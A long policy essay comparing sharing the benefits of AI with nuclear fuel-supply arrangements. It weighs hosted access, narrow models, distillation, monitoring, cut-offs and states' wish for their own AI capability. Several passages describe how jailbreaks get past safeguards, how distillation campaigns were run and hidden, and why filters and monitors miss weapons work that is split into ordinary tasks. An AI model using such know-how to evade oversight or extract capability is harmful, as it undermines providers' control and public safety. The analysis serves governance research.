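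Human review makes this option safer but slower. If each request took half an hour, 20 reviewers working eight-hour days could handle 320 a day, or about 80,000 in a working year. A country with 100,000 tuberculosis patients could not ask one question about each of them. The service would therefore be more useful for national guidelines and drug research than for daily care. Reviewers would also need expertise, because a question about why a strain resists treatment could come from a doctor or from someone who wants to make a strain more resistant.

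### Narrow models for one task

Dennis and colleagues see a case for deliberately spreading AI applications for health, education and farming, even where security concerns justify limits on general-purpose models. For tuberculosis, a provider might supply one model that finds signs of the disease in X-rays and another that uses the bacterium's genes to predict which drugs will work.

The provider hands over more here than in the previous options because the ministry may receive the model's weights, but weights trained only for these tasks carry little risk. Clinics could run the model without an internet connection, and the national laboratory could check it against its own patients' results and fine-tune it for local X-ray machines. The ministry would need to trust the provider mainly at the start, when it might not notice a flaw that affected only rare cases.

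If the provider then withdrew, both models would keep working. The X-ray model might last for years, but the drug model would gradually become less reliable as bacteria developed mutations missing from its training data. The country could retrain it if it had enough engineers. A narrow model can therefore leave a recipient more independent than a supply of pills would, though it also transfers more technology. However, the recipient can use the model only for the task somebody else chose.

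### Monitored access to a general model

Hosted access gives the recipient the widest range of uses. With one general model, the ministry could plan drug deliveries, translate guidelines, analyse trial results and write software for its clinics. The provider would not have to approve each question, though automatic filters would block some. The provider could also offer an older model, limit its speed or give accounts only to named hospitals. Whether users could extract dangerous capability through such access is a separate and harder question.

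Price is one obstacle. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. They suggest subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount. Export loans have been small so far, with the US Export-Import Bank approving less than $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. About a third of the world's population also lacks reliable internet access, which these services require.

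The ministry would have to keep trusting the provider, which could read its requests, some of which might include medical records, and could change the model without warning in ways that made it worse at a task the clinics relied on. If the provider closed the account, the ministry would keep its translated guidelines and any software that could run independently. Everything that used the model would stop immediately unless engineers had prepared an open-weight replacement and had the hardware to run it.

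Some proposals are meant to reduce this dependence by placing copies of the model in recipient countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a frontier model that allied states would train together and then run at licensed sites in several of their countries. Monitors would watch for copying and for fine-tuning that added dangerous abilities, much as inspectors watch nuclear power plants for diverted fuel.

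*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further, describing secure hardware that would prevent the provider from seeing requests or taking the model back. Like a sealed facility, it would also keep the weights and safeguards out of the recipient's reach. This would protect the health ministry from suddenly losing the model or exposing patient records. But the provider could not stop misuse, and nobody could tighten the safeguards later without the recipient's consent.

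## Whether hosted access to a general-purpose model transfers capability

Hosted access keeps a model's weights on the provider's computers, but the customer can still use almost all of the model's capabilities. A general-purpose model can answer a question about spreading a disease as readily as one about treating it. Hosted access is therefore very different from buying electricity from a foreign-fuelled power station, because the buyer cannot turn electricity into a bomb.

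A government could gain dangerous capability through hosted access without obtaining the model's weights. Its staff could ask the model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or train their own model on its answers. They could also use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to do research that the country lacks the people to do. The provider can make all of this slower and riskier, mainly by monitoring its customers, but governments have good reasons to object to being monitored.

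### How much models help with biology and hacking

UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 and published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. One of its experiments tested whether non-experts could write a feasible procedure for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from scratch. Those with a model were almost five times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. UK AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help.

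A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and producing a virus takes considerably more work than writing a procedure. But the result suggests that a model can give a novice some of the guidance they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. A state with its own virologists would gain less from that guidance, but it would have the laboratories to act on it.

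Computer Weekly reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. One model also completed an expert task, the kind a person might need ten years of experience to do. Those systems are now a year old, and the best American models have since completed most of the simulated break-in that UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's risk framework. The company moved work on the model to more secure research systems, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

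UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks a model could complete without help was doubling every eight months. If that continued throughout a five-year agreement, the tasks would become about 180 times as long. A promise of access to a provider's latest model could eventually cover abilities far more dangerous than those the parties had in mind when they signed.

### How well providers' controls hold

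A provider has several chances to stop misuse. It can check who opens an account, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and have staff investigate suspicious accounts. A customer cannot simply switch these safeguards off, as someone with the model's weights could.

Skilled testers can still get past a hosted model's safeguards. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Protection also varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so hosting alone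 does not guarantee that a model is well protected.

A 40-fold increase turns ten minutes into almost seven hours. That would put off many casual users, who also lack the testers' experience, but a government could assign specialists to the problem for months. However, a provider that notices a jailbreak can block it for every customer at once, and the specialists would then have to find another.

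Monitoring a whole country's use would also be difficult because false alarms would far outnumber dangerous requests. Suppose 100,000 officials each send 20 requests a day, and 10 of the 2 million requests come from a weapons project. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 2,000 harmless ones. If each flagged request took half an hour to review, the provider would need about 125 full-time reviewers for this one country.

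That calculation assumes the ten requests look dangerous. Much of the work in a weapons programme is ordinary engineering, statistics and purchasing, and a model that refused to help with those would be of little use to anyone. A careful team could use the hosted model for the ordinary work and rely on its own scientists for the rest. Filters are therefore most useful against people, mostly amateurs, who need help with the most obviously dangerous steps.

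### Turning answers into training data

A customer that wants to keep a model's abilities after losing access can try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Engineers write many prompts that call for a particular skill, such as repairing software. They collect the stronger "teacher" model's answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and use checks such as running the code to discard the bad ones. They then fine-tune a "student" model to predict the remaining answers token by token. The teacher can also generate practice problems or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

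Such a project can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Engineers commonly estimate training compute at six operations per weight for each token. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^18 operations, which is about a thousandth of the amount for which MIRI's draft requires approval. Sixteen H100s could do that in less than half an hour.

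Companies have done this on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said they concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made in about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The counts are Anthropic's own, and the company supports the chip export controls that it says these findings justify. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security.

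Even 16 million exchanges, at 1,000 tokens each, would come to only 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth the size of the largest known training sets. Distillation therefore works best on a model that is already competent, and it mainly improves the skills the examples cover. It cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, as AsiaOne also reports.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason their models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the companies' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The American lead on an index of more than 50 benchmarks fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. SCSP warns that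 such figures cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own progress.

A state without an AI industry could not expect the same results, because the Chinese companies started with strong engineers and models. But it could use a hosted model to improve a particular skill in an open-weight one. If the provider's filters blocked answers on hazardous biology, the open-weight model would improve little in that subject. Coding ability is much harder to withhold because many legitimate customers pay for it, and it is also useful for hacking and building AI. As Anthropic points out, the open-weight model would probably not acquire the hosted model's safeguards.

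A benefit-sharing clause could make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, but a national contract would create a lot of legitimate traffic to hide them in. If 100,000 officials each sent 20 requests a day, they would produce 2 million requests daily. DeepSeek's campaign involved about 150,000 exchanges, less than a tenth of that. Anthropic also found that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which a clause might well subsidise.

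### AI agents in place of research staff

Distillation and fine-tuning both need engineers, and many recipients have few, but AI agents could do some of the engineering. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the increase may not come from better agents alone, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave them.

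Agents can also replace some of the advice that researchers get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reported in September that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. This kind of help draws on tacit knowledge, which a small laboratory abroad would otherwise struggle to obtain. Such a laboratory would probably gain less from an agent than OpenAI's researchers do, because OpenAI's agents can work directly with the company's code and systems.

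Outside customers already use such agents for long tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent tool for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

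A recipient would still need people who can tell good work from bad. If a project required five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, an unsupervised agent would complete all five only about 2% of the time. If staff could recognise failures and allow up to three independent attempts at each task, the chance of success would rise to 84% for each task and about 42% for all five.

Staff can easily recognise a failure when a program crashes, but not when they have to decide which experiment to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on both kinds of work for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI. When they asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable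 Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and choose which results to pursue. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully in a recent six-month period.

The recipient would also need chips to run the experiments that hosted agents design, even though the agents themselves run on the provider's computers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. In this model, if agents multiplied a recipient's research labour by ten and its compute stayed the same, it would progress about 3.5 times as fast. If it had a hundredth of a leading company's compute, it would need about 43 times the company's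 labour to keep pace.

The exponents are rough, and the model describes companies looking for new methods. A country that only wanted to repeat published work would need less labour and compute. Agents would probably help it most with fine-tuning an existing model, because this takes few chips and its staff can test the results. A government could also use fine-tuning to adapt an open-weight model for weapons research or hacking.

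The evidence from AI companies is hard to apply to such a country. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the new pace could be 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50%, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Either way, Anthropic already had expert staff and many chips.

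Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes its unpublished knowledge would still help competitors, including those with capable agents of their own.

Cost limits how much of this work a recipient could do. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. A provider could set quotas that allowed plenty of ordinary requests but not a research programme, but it would need a separate quota for each account rather than one for the whole country. At one cent each, 2 million requests a day from officials would cost $20,000, less than the daily usage of one of those heavy users.

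### What logs and cut-offs can achieve

Supporters of hosted access could reply that the provider can record every request, limit use and end the service. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. But stopping such campaigns was harder than identifying them. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place, and a single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

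A government with official accounts would be easier to hold responsible than a reseller's anonymous customer. The provider would know which ministry had each account, and the government would have a useful service to lose. Officials with something to hide could still buy access through a reseller, but a provider that traced them could treat the purchase as a sign of bad faith.

A provider can quickly limit a model, but users may shift their work to others. In the week after OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A recipient that lost access to one model could likewise turn to another provider or to an open-weight model.

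Cutting off access stops new help, but the recipient keeps its working code, its training examples and any student model it has built. The threat of a cutoff is therefore strongest against a project that needs help for years, such as an AI research programme, and does little to deter a hacker who already has the one working exploit they need.

### Governments that keep their requests secret

A provider needs information to monitor a customer, and the customer may refuse to give it. Requests could reveal patients' records, or secrets such as a finance ministry's plan to devalue the currency. A foreign ministry preparing to negotiate with the provider's government could hardly use the service.

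Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns gives such customers more reason to worry. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. It also matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic was investigating fraud, but any government could see from the account how much a provider can learn about its users.

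Nuclear inspections rarely raise this problem so acutely. Inspectors can account for a power station's fuel without learning who uses the electricity or why. With a general-purpose model, the content of a request may be the only sign of whether the work is civilian or military.

A provider can run some checks without reading the content of requests. Anthropic identified the Chinese campaigns partly from internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. Similar data could show that an account was sending unusually large numbers of requests or running agents day and night, but not that a short question came from a weapons laboratory. A provider that agreed not to read requests would therefore keep some protection against large-scale distillation but lose most of its protection against misuse.

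A program could read the requests instead of a person. Johnston and colleagues used an automated, privacy-protecting system to analyse how people used Codex, and could still estimate how long the requested tasks would take a human. A provider could run a similar program on a ministry's requests and show its staff only the alerts. But staff would have to investigate those alerts, and if the program raised 2,000 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, they would still read many confidential requests that were harmless.

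Reviewers from the recipient country could check the alerts first and pass on only the serious ones. They would understand the context better, and most of the sensitive material would stay in the country. This could work well against a criminal with a stolen account or an official acting alone, but it would work badly if the government itself were behind the misuse, because the reviewers would answer to it. A neutral international body would be more independent, but both sides would have to trust it with their secrets.

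A government could also run a weaker model on its own computers for confidential documents and use the monitored service for everything else. That would be enough for many tasks, such as translating diplomatic cables, that do not require the best model available. It would work less well for finding flaws in the government's own networks. That work benefits from the most capable model and involves very sensitive information, but it is so similar to attacking someone else's network that a provider would particularly want to monitor it.

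### Which services leave the capability with the provider

How well a provider can share a model's results without sharing its capability depends on what and how much customers can request. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the provider can monitor requests.

| Service | Help with weapons or attacks | Material for distillation | Help with building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed task, such as turning clinic notes into a standard form | Very little | Examples of that task only | Almost none |
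| Chat accounts with filters and daily limits | Some, mainly for novices who get past the filters | Small sets of examples | Advice and short pieces of code |
| API access in bulk | Similar to chat, with many more attempts | Large sets of examples | Considerable, if the customer has engineers |
| Research agents | The most, because agents can do technical work as well as explain it | Records of complete tasks | The most, if the customer has chips and good judgement |

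The comparison with electricity works well for a fixed task, even when a general-purpose model performs it. The provider writes the instructions, the user supplies only the notes, and the software can reject any answer that does not fit the form. Such a service also needs little monitoring, so a ministry could keep more of its data private.

Filtered chat is riskier, but it still leaves the provider with more control than handing over the weights would. The provider can improve the filters, investigate suspicious accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. A government could get some help with a weapon through filtered chat, but it would have to work around the controls and risk discovery.

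The comparison with electricity mostly fails for bulk access and research agents. The weights stay with the provider, but the customer can acquire training data, software and experience that remain useful after the service ends. Research agents in particular are closer to a loan of skilled staff, and the drafters of a clause offering them would need to consider what compute and weights the recipient already had.

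Confidentiality makes the more powerful services much harder to share safely. If a defence ministry wanted research agents but refused all monitoring of their work, it would be asking for the most capable service under the weakest controls. The provider could still limit the ministry's spending or close its account, but it would have little idea when to do so.

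## Why states want their own capability

A monitored service leaves its users dependent on the provider, and many governments have refused that kind of dependence in nuclear energy. Suppliers have offered reliable reactor fuel to states that give up enrichment, but few have made a binding promise to give it up. Some feared that the supplier would stop deliveries, and a few probably wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Governments that want their own AI also have mixed motives, so a better guarantee of service would satisfy only some of them.

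### Two readings of the "inalienable right"

Article IV of the NPT does not say whether its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment and reprocessing. On the broad reading it does, because making fuel is part of producing nuclear energy. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, a briefing from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, reports that Iran took this position in a paper for the 2026 review conference. The Non-Aligned group, made up mostly of developing countries, also asserted that each party may set its own fuel-cycle policy.

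On the narrow reading, a right to nuclear energy does not include every way of making fuel. *What's Intent Got to Do With It* points out that the NPT's drafters knew about enrichment and reprocessing and deliberately left them out of Article IV. In *The Untapped Potential of the NPT*, Sokolski (2010) called for reinterpreting the treaty, but acknowledged that the 2010 review conference had just ruled out any new interpretation that would limit the right.

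In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), a former US State Department official, takes a position between the two. He argues that the treaty names no right to any particular technology but generally permits enrichment under inspection, as long as the state is not making weapons. The United States said this to other governments during the negotiations and to its own Senate in 1968. A state that hides nuclear work from inspectors, as Iran did, can no longer expect others to presume that its programme is peaceful. Goodman's reading fits the evidence best because it is consistent with both the drafters' silence and the fact that Germany, Japan and the Netherlands enrich uranium without breaking the treaty.

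During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments that would have created rights to fuel-cycle technology and obliged suppliers to provide fuel, but the amendments failed. The United States said the promise of "the fullest possible exchange" would not override its export controls or compel anyone to supply anything. Developing countries were therefore free to enrich uranium for their own fuel, but had no guarantee that anyone would sell them fuel or help them make it. A supplier worried about proliferation should have wanted almost the opposite, with fuel supplies guaranteed and enrichment restricted.

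In 2004 President George W. Bush offered reliable access to nuclear fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Some governments suspected he was trying to take away a right they already had. Negotiators could reduce this kind of suspicion about an AI clause by settling at the start what a party may build for itself and what the others must supply.

### Iran's investment in a French enrichment plant

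Iran had already tried relying on a foreign plant. Eurodif, founded in 1973, was a joint venture in which several countries paid for an enrichment plant in France and shared its output, but only France had access to the technology. In 1974 the Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

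Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, at first because Iran no longer wanted it. After the 1979 revolution the new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion. By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused, although Iran still owned an indirect share of the company.

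According to the Washington Institute's *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Iranian officials say that American pressure led France to withhold uranium produced at a plant that Iran partly owned, and that Iran can never again rely only on foreign fuel. The episode is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Iran cancelled first. But it shows that owning part of a foreign plant gives a state little protection. Iran eventually got money from its investment, whereas a country with reactors to run would have needed fuel years earlier. Forethought's proposal to give outside states a share of an AI project's profits would leave those states similarly exposed, because without votes they could not make the project keep serving them.

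### A fuel reserve that no state has used

The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal supply. The investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative contributed $50 million towards it. They and governments including the United States, Kuwait and Norway initially pledged a total of $150 million to cover its costs until 2036, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*.

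Developing states were suspicious of international fuel banks from the beginning. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An Uncertain Future for International Fuel Banks* (2010) reported that they had refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency even consider proposals for a bank, and called their concerns justifiable. The bank that opened in 2019 does not require its customers to give up uranium enrichment.

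The IAEA's uranium bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which the agency estimates is enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. Under IAEA rules, a state can buy from the bank only if it has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances and failed to find another seller. The agency must also have found no diversion of the state's declared material, and its board must have no unresolved inspection issue with that state. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel. It needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

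The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* repeats a Kazakh news agency's report in which the plant's operator said that no state had yet asked for any of the uranium. The bank can still be useful as insurance even if nobody draws on it, but it offers least to the states most likely to have their supply cut off. Iran, for example, could not have qualified in September 2026, when the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. A customer must also find a company to turn the uranium into fuel rods, which few countries make. The Washington Institute points out that the bank did not persuade Iran to stop its centrifuges.

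### What the Emirates received for renouncing enrichment

The United Arab Emirates accepted the kind of bargain that Iran refused. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It also agreed to additional IAEA inspections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

In return, the UAE got American nuclear cooperation. It needed this even though the South Korean company Kepco built its four reactors at Barakah, because the design used substantial American technology and the American firm Westinghouse was a key contractor. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) describes the plant's electricity as particularly helpful after Iran attacked gas installations that year.

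The Emirates probably gave up little by making the promise, since they had no enrichment industry to close. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, the agreement also lets them revisit its terms if the United States offers enrichment or reprocessing technology elsewhere in the region.

The United States had trouble getting other countries to accept similar terms, and rival suppliers did not insist on them, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that Vietnam renounced enrichment only in the preamble to its agreement, which is not legally binding. Saudi Arabia refused to renounce enrichment during more than a decade of talks and then got a better offer. The agreement it signed in July 2026 includes a path to enriching uranium to as much as 20%, according to Arms Control Association (2026), which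 reviewed the text. The agreement also does not require the additional inspections that the Emirates accepted.

The Saudi agreement could lead the Emirates to reopen their own. A state considering an AI clause would likewise have reason to wait if it expected later signatories to get more. Promising all signatories equal treatment would remove that reason, but then one generous exception could raise what the supplier owed everyone else.

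### Why motives are hard to tell apart

Saudi officials have given more than one reason for wanting a nuclear programme. In 2023 the energy minister said the country would make fuel for its own use and for export. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Both statements may have been sincere, and the same enrichment plant could serve both aims.

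Governments that want their own AI have a similar range of possible motives.

| Motive | What a government might ask for | Whether a reliable service would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a cut-off | Weights and chips on its own territory | Possibly, if it believes the guarantee |
| Industry and jobs | Data centres, training and work for local companies | Partly, because local firms could build on the service |
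| Prestige | A national model that others recognise | Probably not |
| Control over language and values | A say over training data and how the model answers | Possibly, if the provider allows enough changes |
| A weapons option | Weights, chips and engineers that no foreigner monitors | No |

A government can have several of these motives at once, and its ministries may disagree about which matters most. It may also want a latent capability before deciding whether to use it. Officials who do want a weapon can cite real jobs and fears of being cut off, so the reasons they give may be true but incomplete.

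Outsiders sometimes look for requests that make little commercial sense. Saudi Arabia's known uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, according to a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency that the Arms Control Association cites. This weakens the business case for Saudi Arabia producing its own fuel. But a state that fears a supply cut-off may accept higher costs, and so may one that wants prestige.

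Offering reliable supply is a better test of a state's motives, because a state that fears only a cut-off has good reason to accept. But a state with purely civilian aims might refuse because it doubted the supplier's promise, and a state that wanted a weapons option might accept the offer and continue its own programme, much as Iran bought Russian fuel while enriching uranium at home. Iranian officials call that enrichment a backup for the Russian supply, though the Washington Institute thinks they also want to preserve a weapons option.

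A government's intentions are harder to judge with AI than with uranium. Inspectors could see that Iran had no civilian use for so much uranium enriched to 60%. A government that asks for 10,000 chips and an unmonitored model may want to train a system in its own language, and outsiders could not tell from the request whether it also wanted help with cyberattacks.

### Calls for AI sovereignty

Developing countries have asked for the means to build AI as well as access to it. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity that China had proposed and more than 140 states co-sponsored. It called for help to developing countries and for a non-discriminatory business environment, wording similar to "without discrimination" in Article IV. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, asked the UN to lead on AI governance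 and defended every country's right to develop its own capacity.

In February 2026 India hosted the first major international AI summit in a developing country. The summit's declaration referred to a charter on wider access to basic AI resources, but the charter is voluntary. India was also paying for chips that its researchers and companies could use cheaply. At the summit, the Indian company Sarvam AI presented models it had trained for Indian languages. A foreign provider could offer good translation, but it would decide which languages to improve first and how its model handled disputed questions of history or religion.

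European governments are wealthy, and many are American allies, but they still want more independence in AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, which initially included €20 billion for very large computing centres. European officials present such spending partly as a way to rely less on foreign technology. European armed forces will also use AI, but Europe's position is good evidence that a state can want its own capability without planning to break an agreement.

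### Cut-offs since 2025

Recent restrictions give these governments some reason to worry. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were officially unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in January 2025. Anthropic also excluded Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was available in most of the world, which helps explain why a state might prefer downloadable weights to an account with a provider.

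American chip policy has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could buy. It withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. In April it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to meet earlier limits, and in July it said it would allow sales again. Most of the countries covered by the January rule lost nothing in the end, but they learned that Washington might limit their chip purchases and reverse its policy within four months.

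Companies can cut customers off as well. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses that were majority-owned from countries such as China, wherever they operated. Two months earlier Microsoft had suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An American company had applied European sanctions to a business operating in India. A recipient of hosted AI would fear something similar, although this case did not involve an AI model.

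Some of these cases should worry an ordinary customer much more than others. Most of the countries without access to the main chatbots were rivals of the United States or under sanctions, and a state on good terms with Washington faces less risk. But relations can change during a long agreement, and a government whose hospitals and tax offices depend on one provider cannot switch quickly.

### When a benefit becomes a means of pressure

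A supplier can gain influence without cutting anyone off. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could use their control of the technology to extract political concessions, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do. A supplier could also require recipients to use only its own cloud services, or forbid them to develop competing models. If the supplier later broke its promise to share a benefit, a country that had planned around that benefit could be more vulnerable than if it had never received it.

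Enforcing an AI agreement depends on the supplier's power to withdraw a service from a state that cheats, but the supplier can use the same power to threaten a state over its votes at the UN. Dennis and colleagues observe that people who care about self-determination see this influence as a danger, while those with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage.

Some critics think benefit sharing will reinforce the lead a few countries have. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" may amount to dependency, and expect the present approach to concentrate power further in the United States and China. Among the discouraging precedents they cite, countries that provided genetic resources for research abroad usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. They suggest that India might get better terms because AI companies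 want access to its large market, but few developing countries have that advantage.

Critics quoted by MP-IDSA also argue that, under the nuclear rules, advanced industrial countries may enjoy a broader "inalienable right" in practice than other states without nuclear weapons. Goodman replies that there is little evidence of export controls infringing anyone's rights. Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30, and the IAEA's yearly spending on technical help rose from $2.5 million to $156 million by 2024. These figures show wider access to nuclear energy, but the complaint concerns enrichment, which suppliers have continued to restrict.

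An AI agreement could invite the same complaint with more justification. MIRI's draft, for example, would give the United States and China a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment. The restrictions might still be necessary for safety, but other states would have to accept them from the two countries that had gained most from building AI without such limits.

### What would make supply credible

Using several suppliers is the simplest protection, because a ministry that can move its work between American, Chinese and European models is harder to pressure than one with a single contract. The ministry would have to keep its software compatible and test the replacements, and using two companies from the same country would not protect it from that country's government. Using several suppliers transfers no more capability than hosted access does, but it weakens enforcement, because a state that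 lost one service for misuse could turn to another. To prevent this, the agreement would have to bind all the main suppliers to the same grounds for suspension.

Stockpiles work well for nuclear fuel, and Arms Control Today's *National Fuel Stockpiles* presents them as an alternative to national enrichment plants. Several years' worth of fresh reactor fuel could supply a country through a long dispute, and the country would still need an enrichment plant to turn that fuel into a bomb. AI has no equally harmless reserve. A country can't stockpile answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, so it would have to store a model and the chips to run it, which would give it the capability itself. A safer reserve would hold only narrow models, or an older general one that anyone can already download, to keep essential services running.

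Neutral hosting would put the model in a third country or under an international body, much as Kazakhstan stores the IAEA's uranium. The supplier could no longer end the service alone, and the recipient would never hold the weights. However, the host would hold them unless the hardware kept them sealed, and thieves would have another target. Stored uranium needs little attention, but a model needs updates and replacement chips, which the supplier's government could block. The IAEA owns its uranium outright, and a neutral host would need similarly secure rights to its machines and model.

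A state might instead ask for a role in producing the service. The Washington Institute describes uranium enrichment ventures in which each partner carries out a different step, and others in which a country hosts a "black box" plant that foreigners run. If partners divided up the training of a model, each would gain skills it could use elsewhere. A black-box data centre would transfer less, unless the host seized it.

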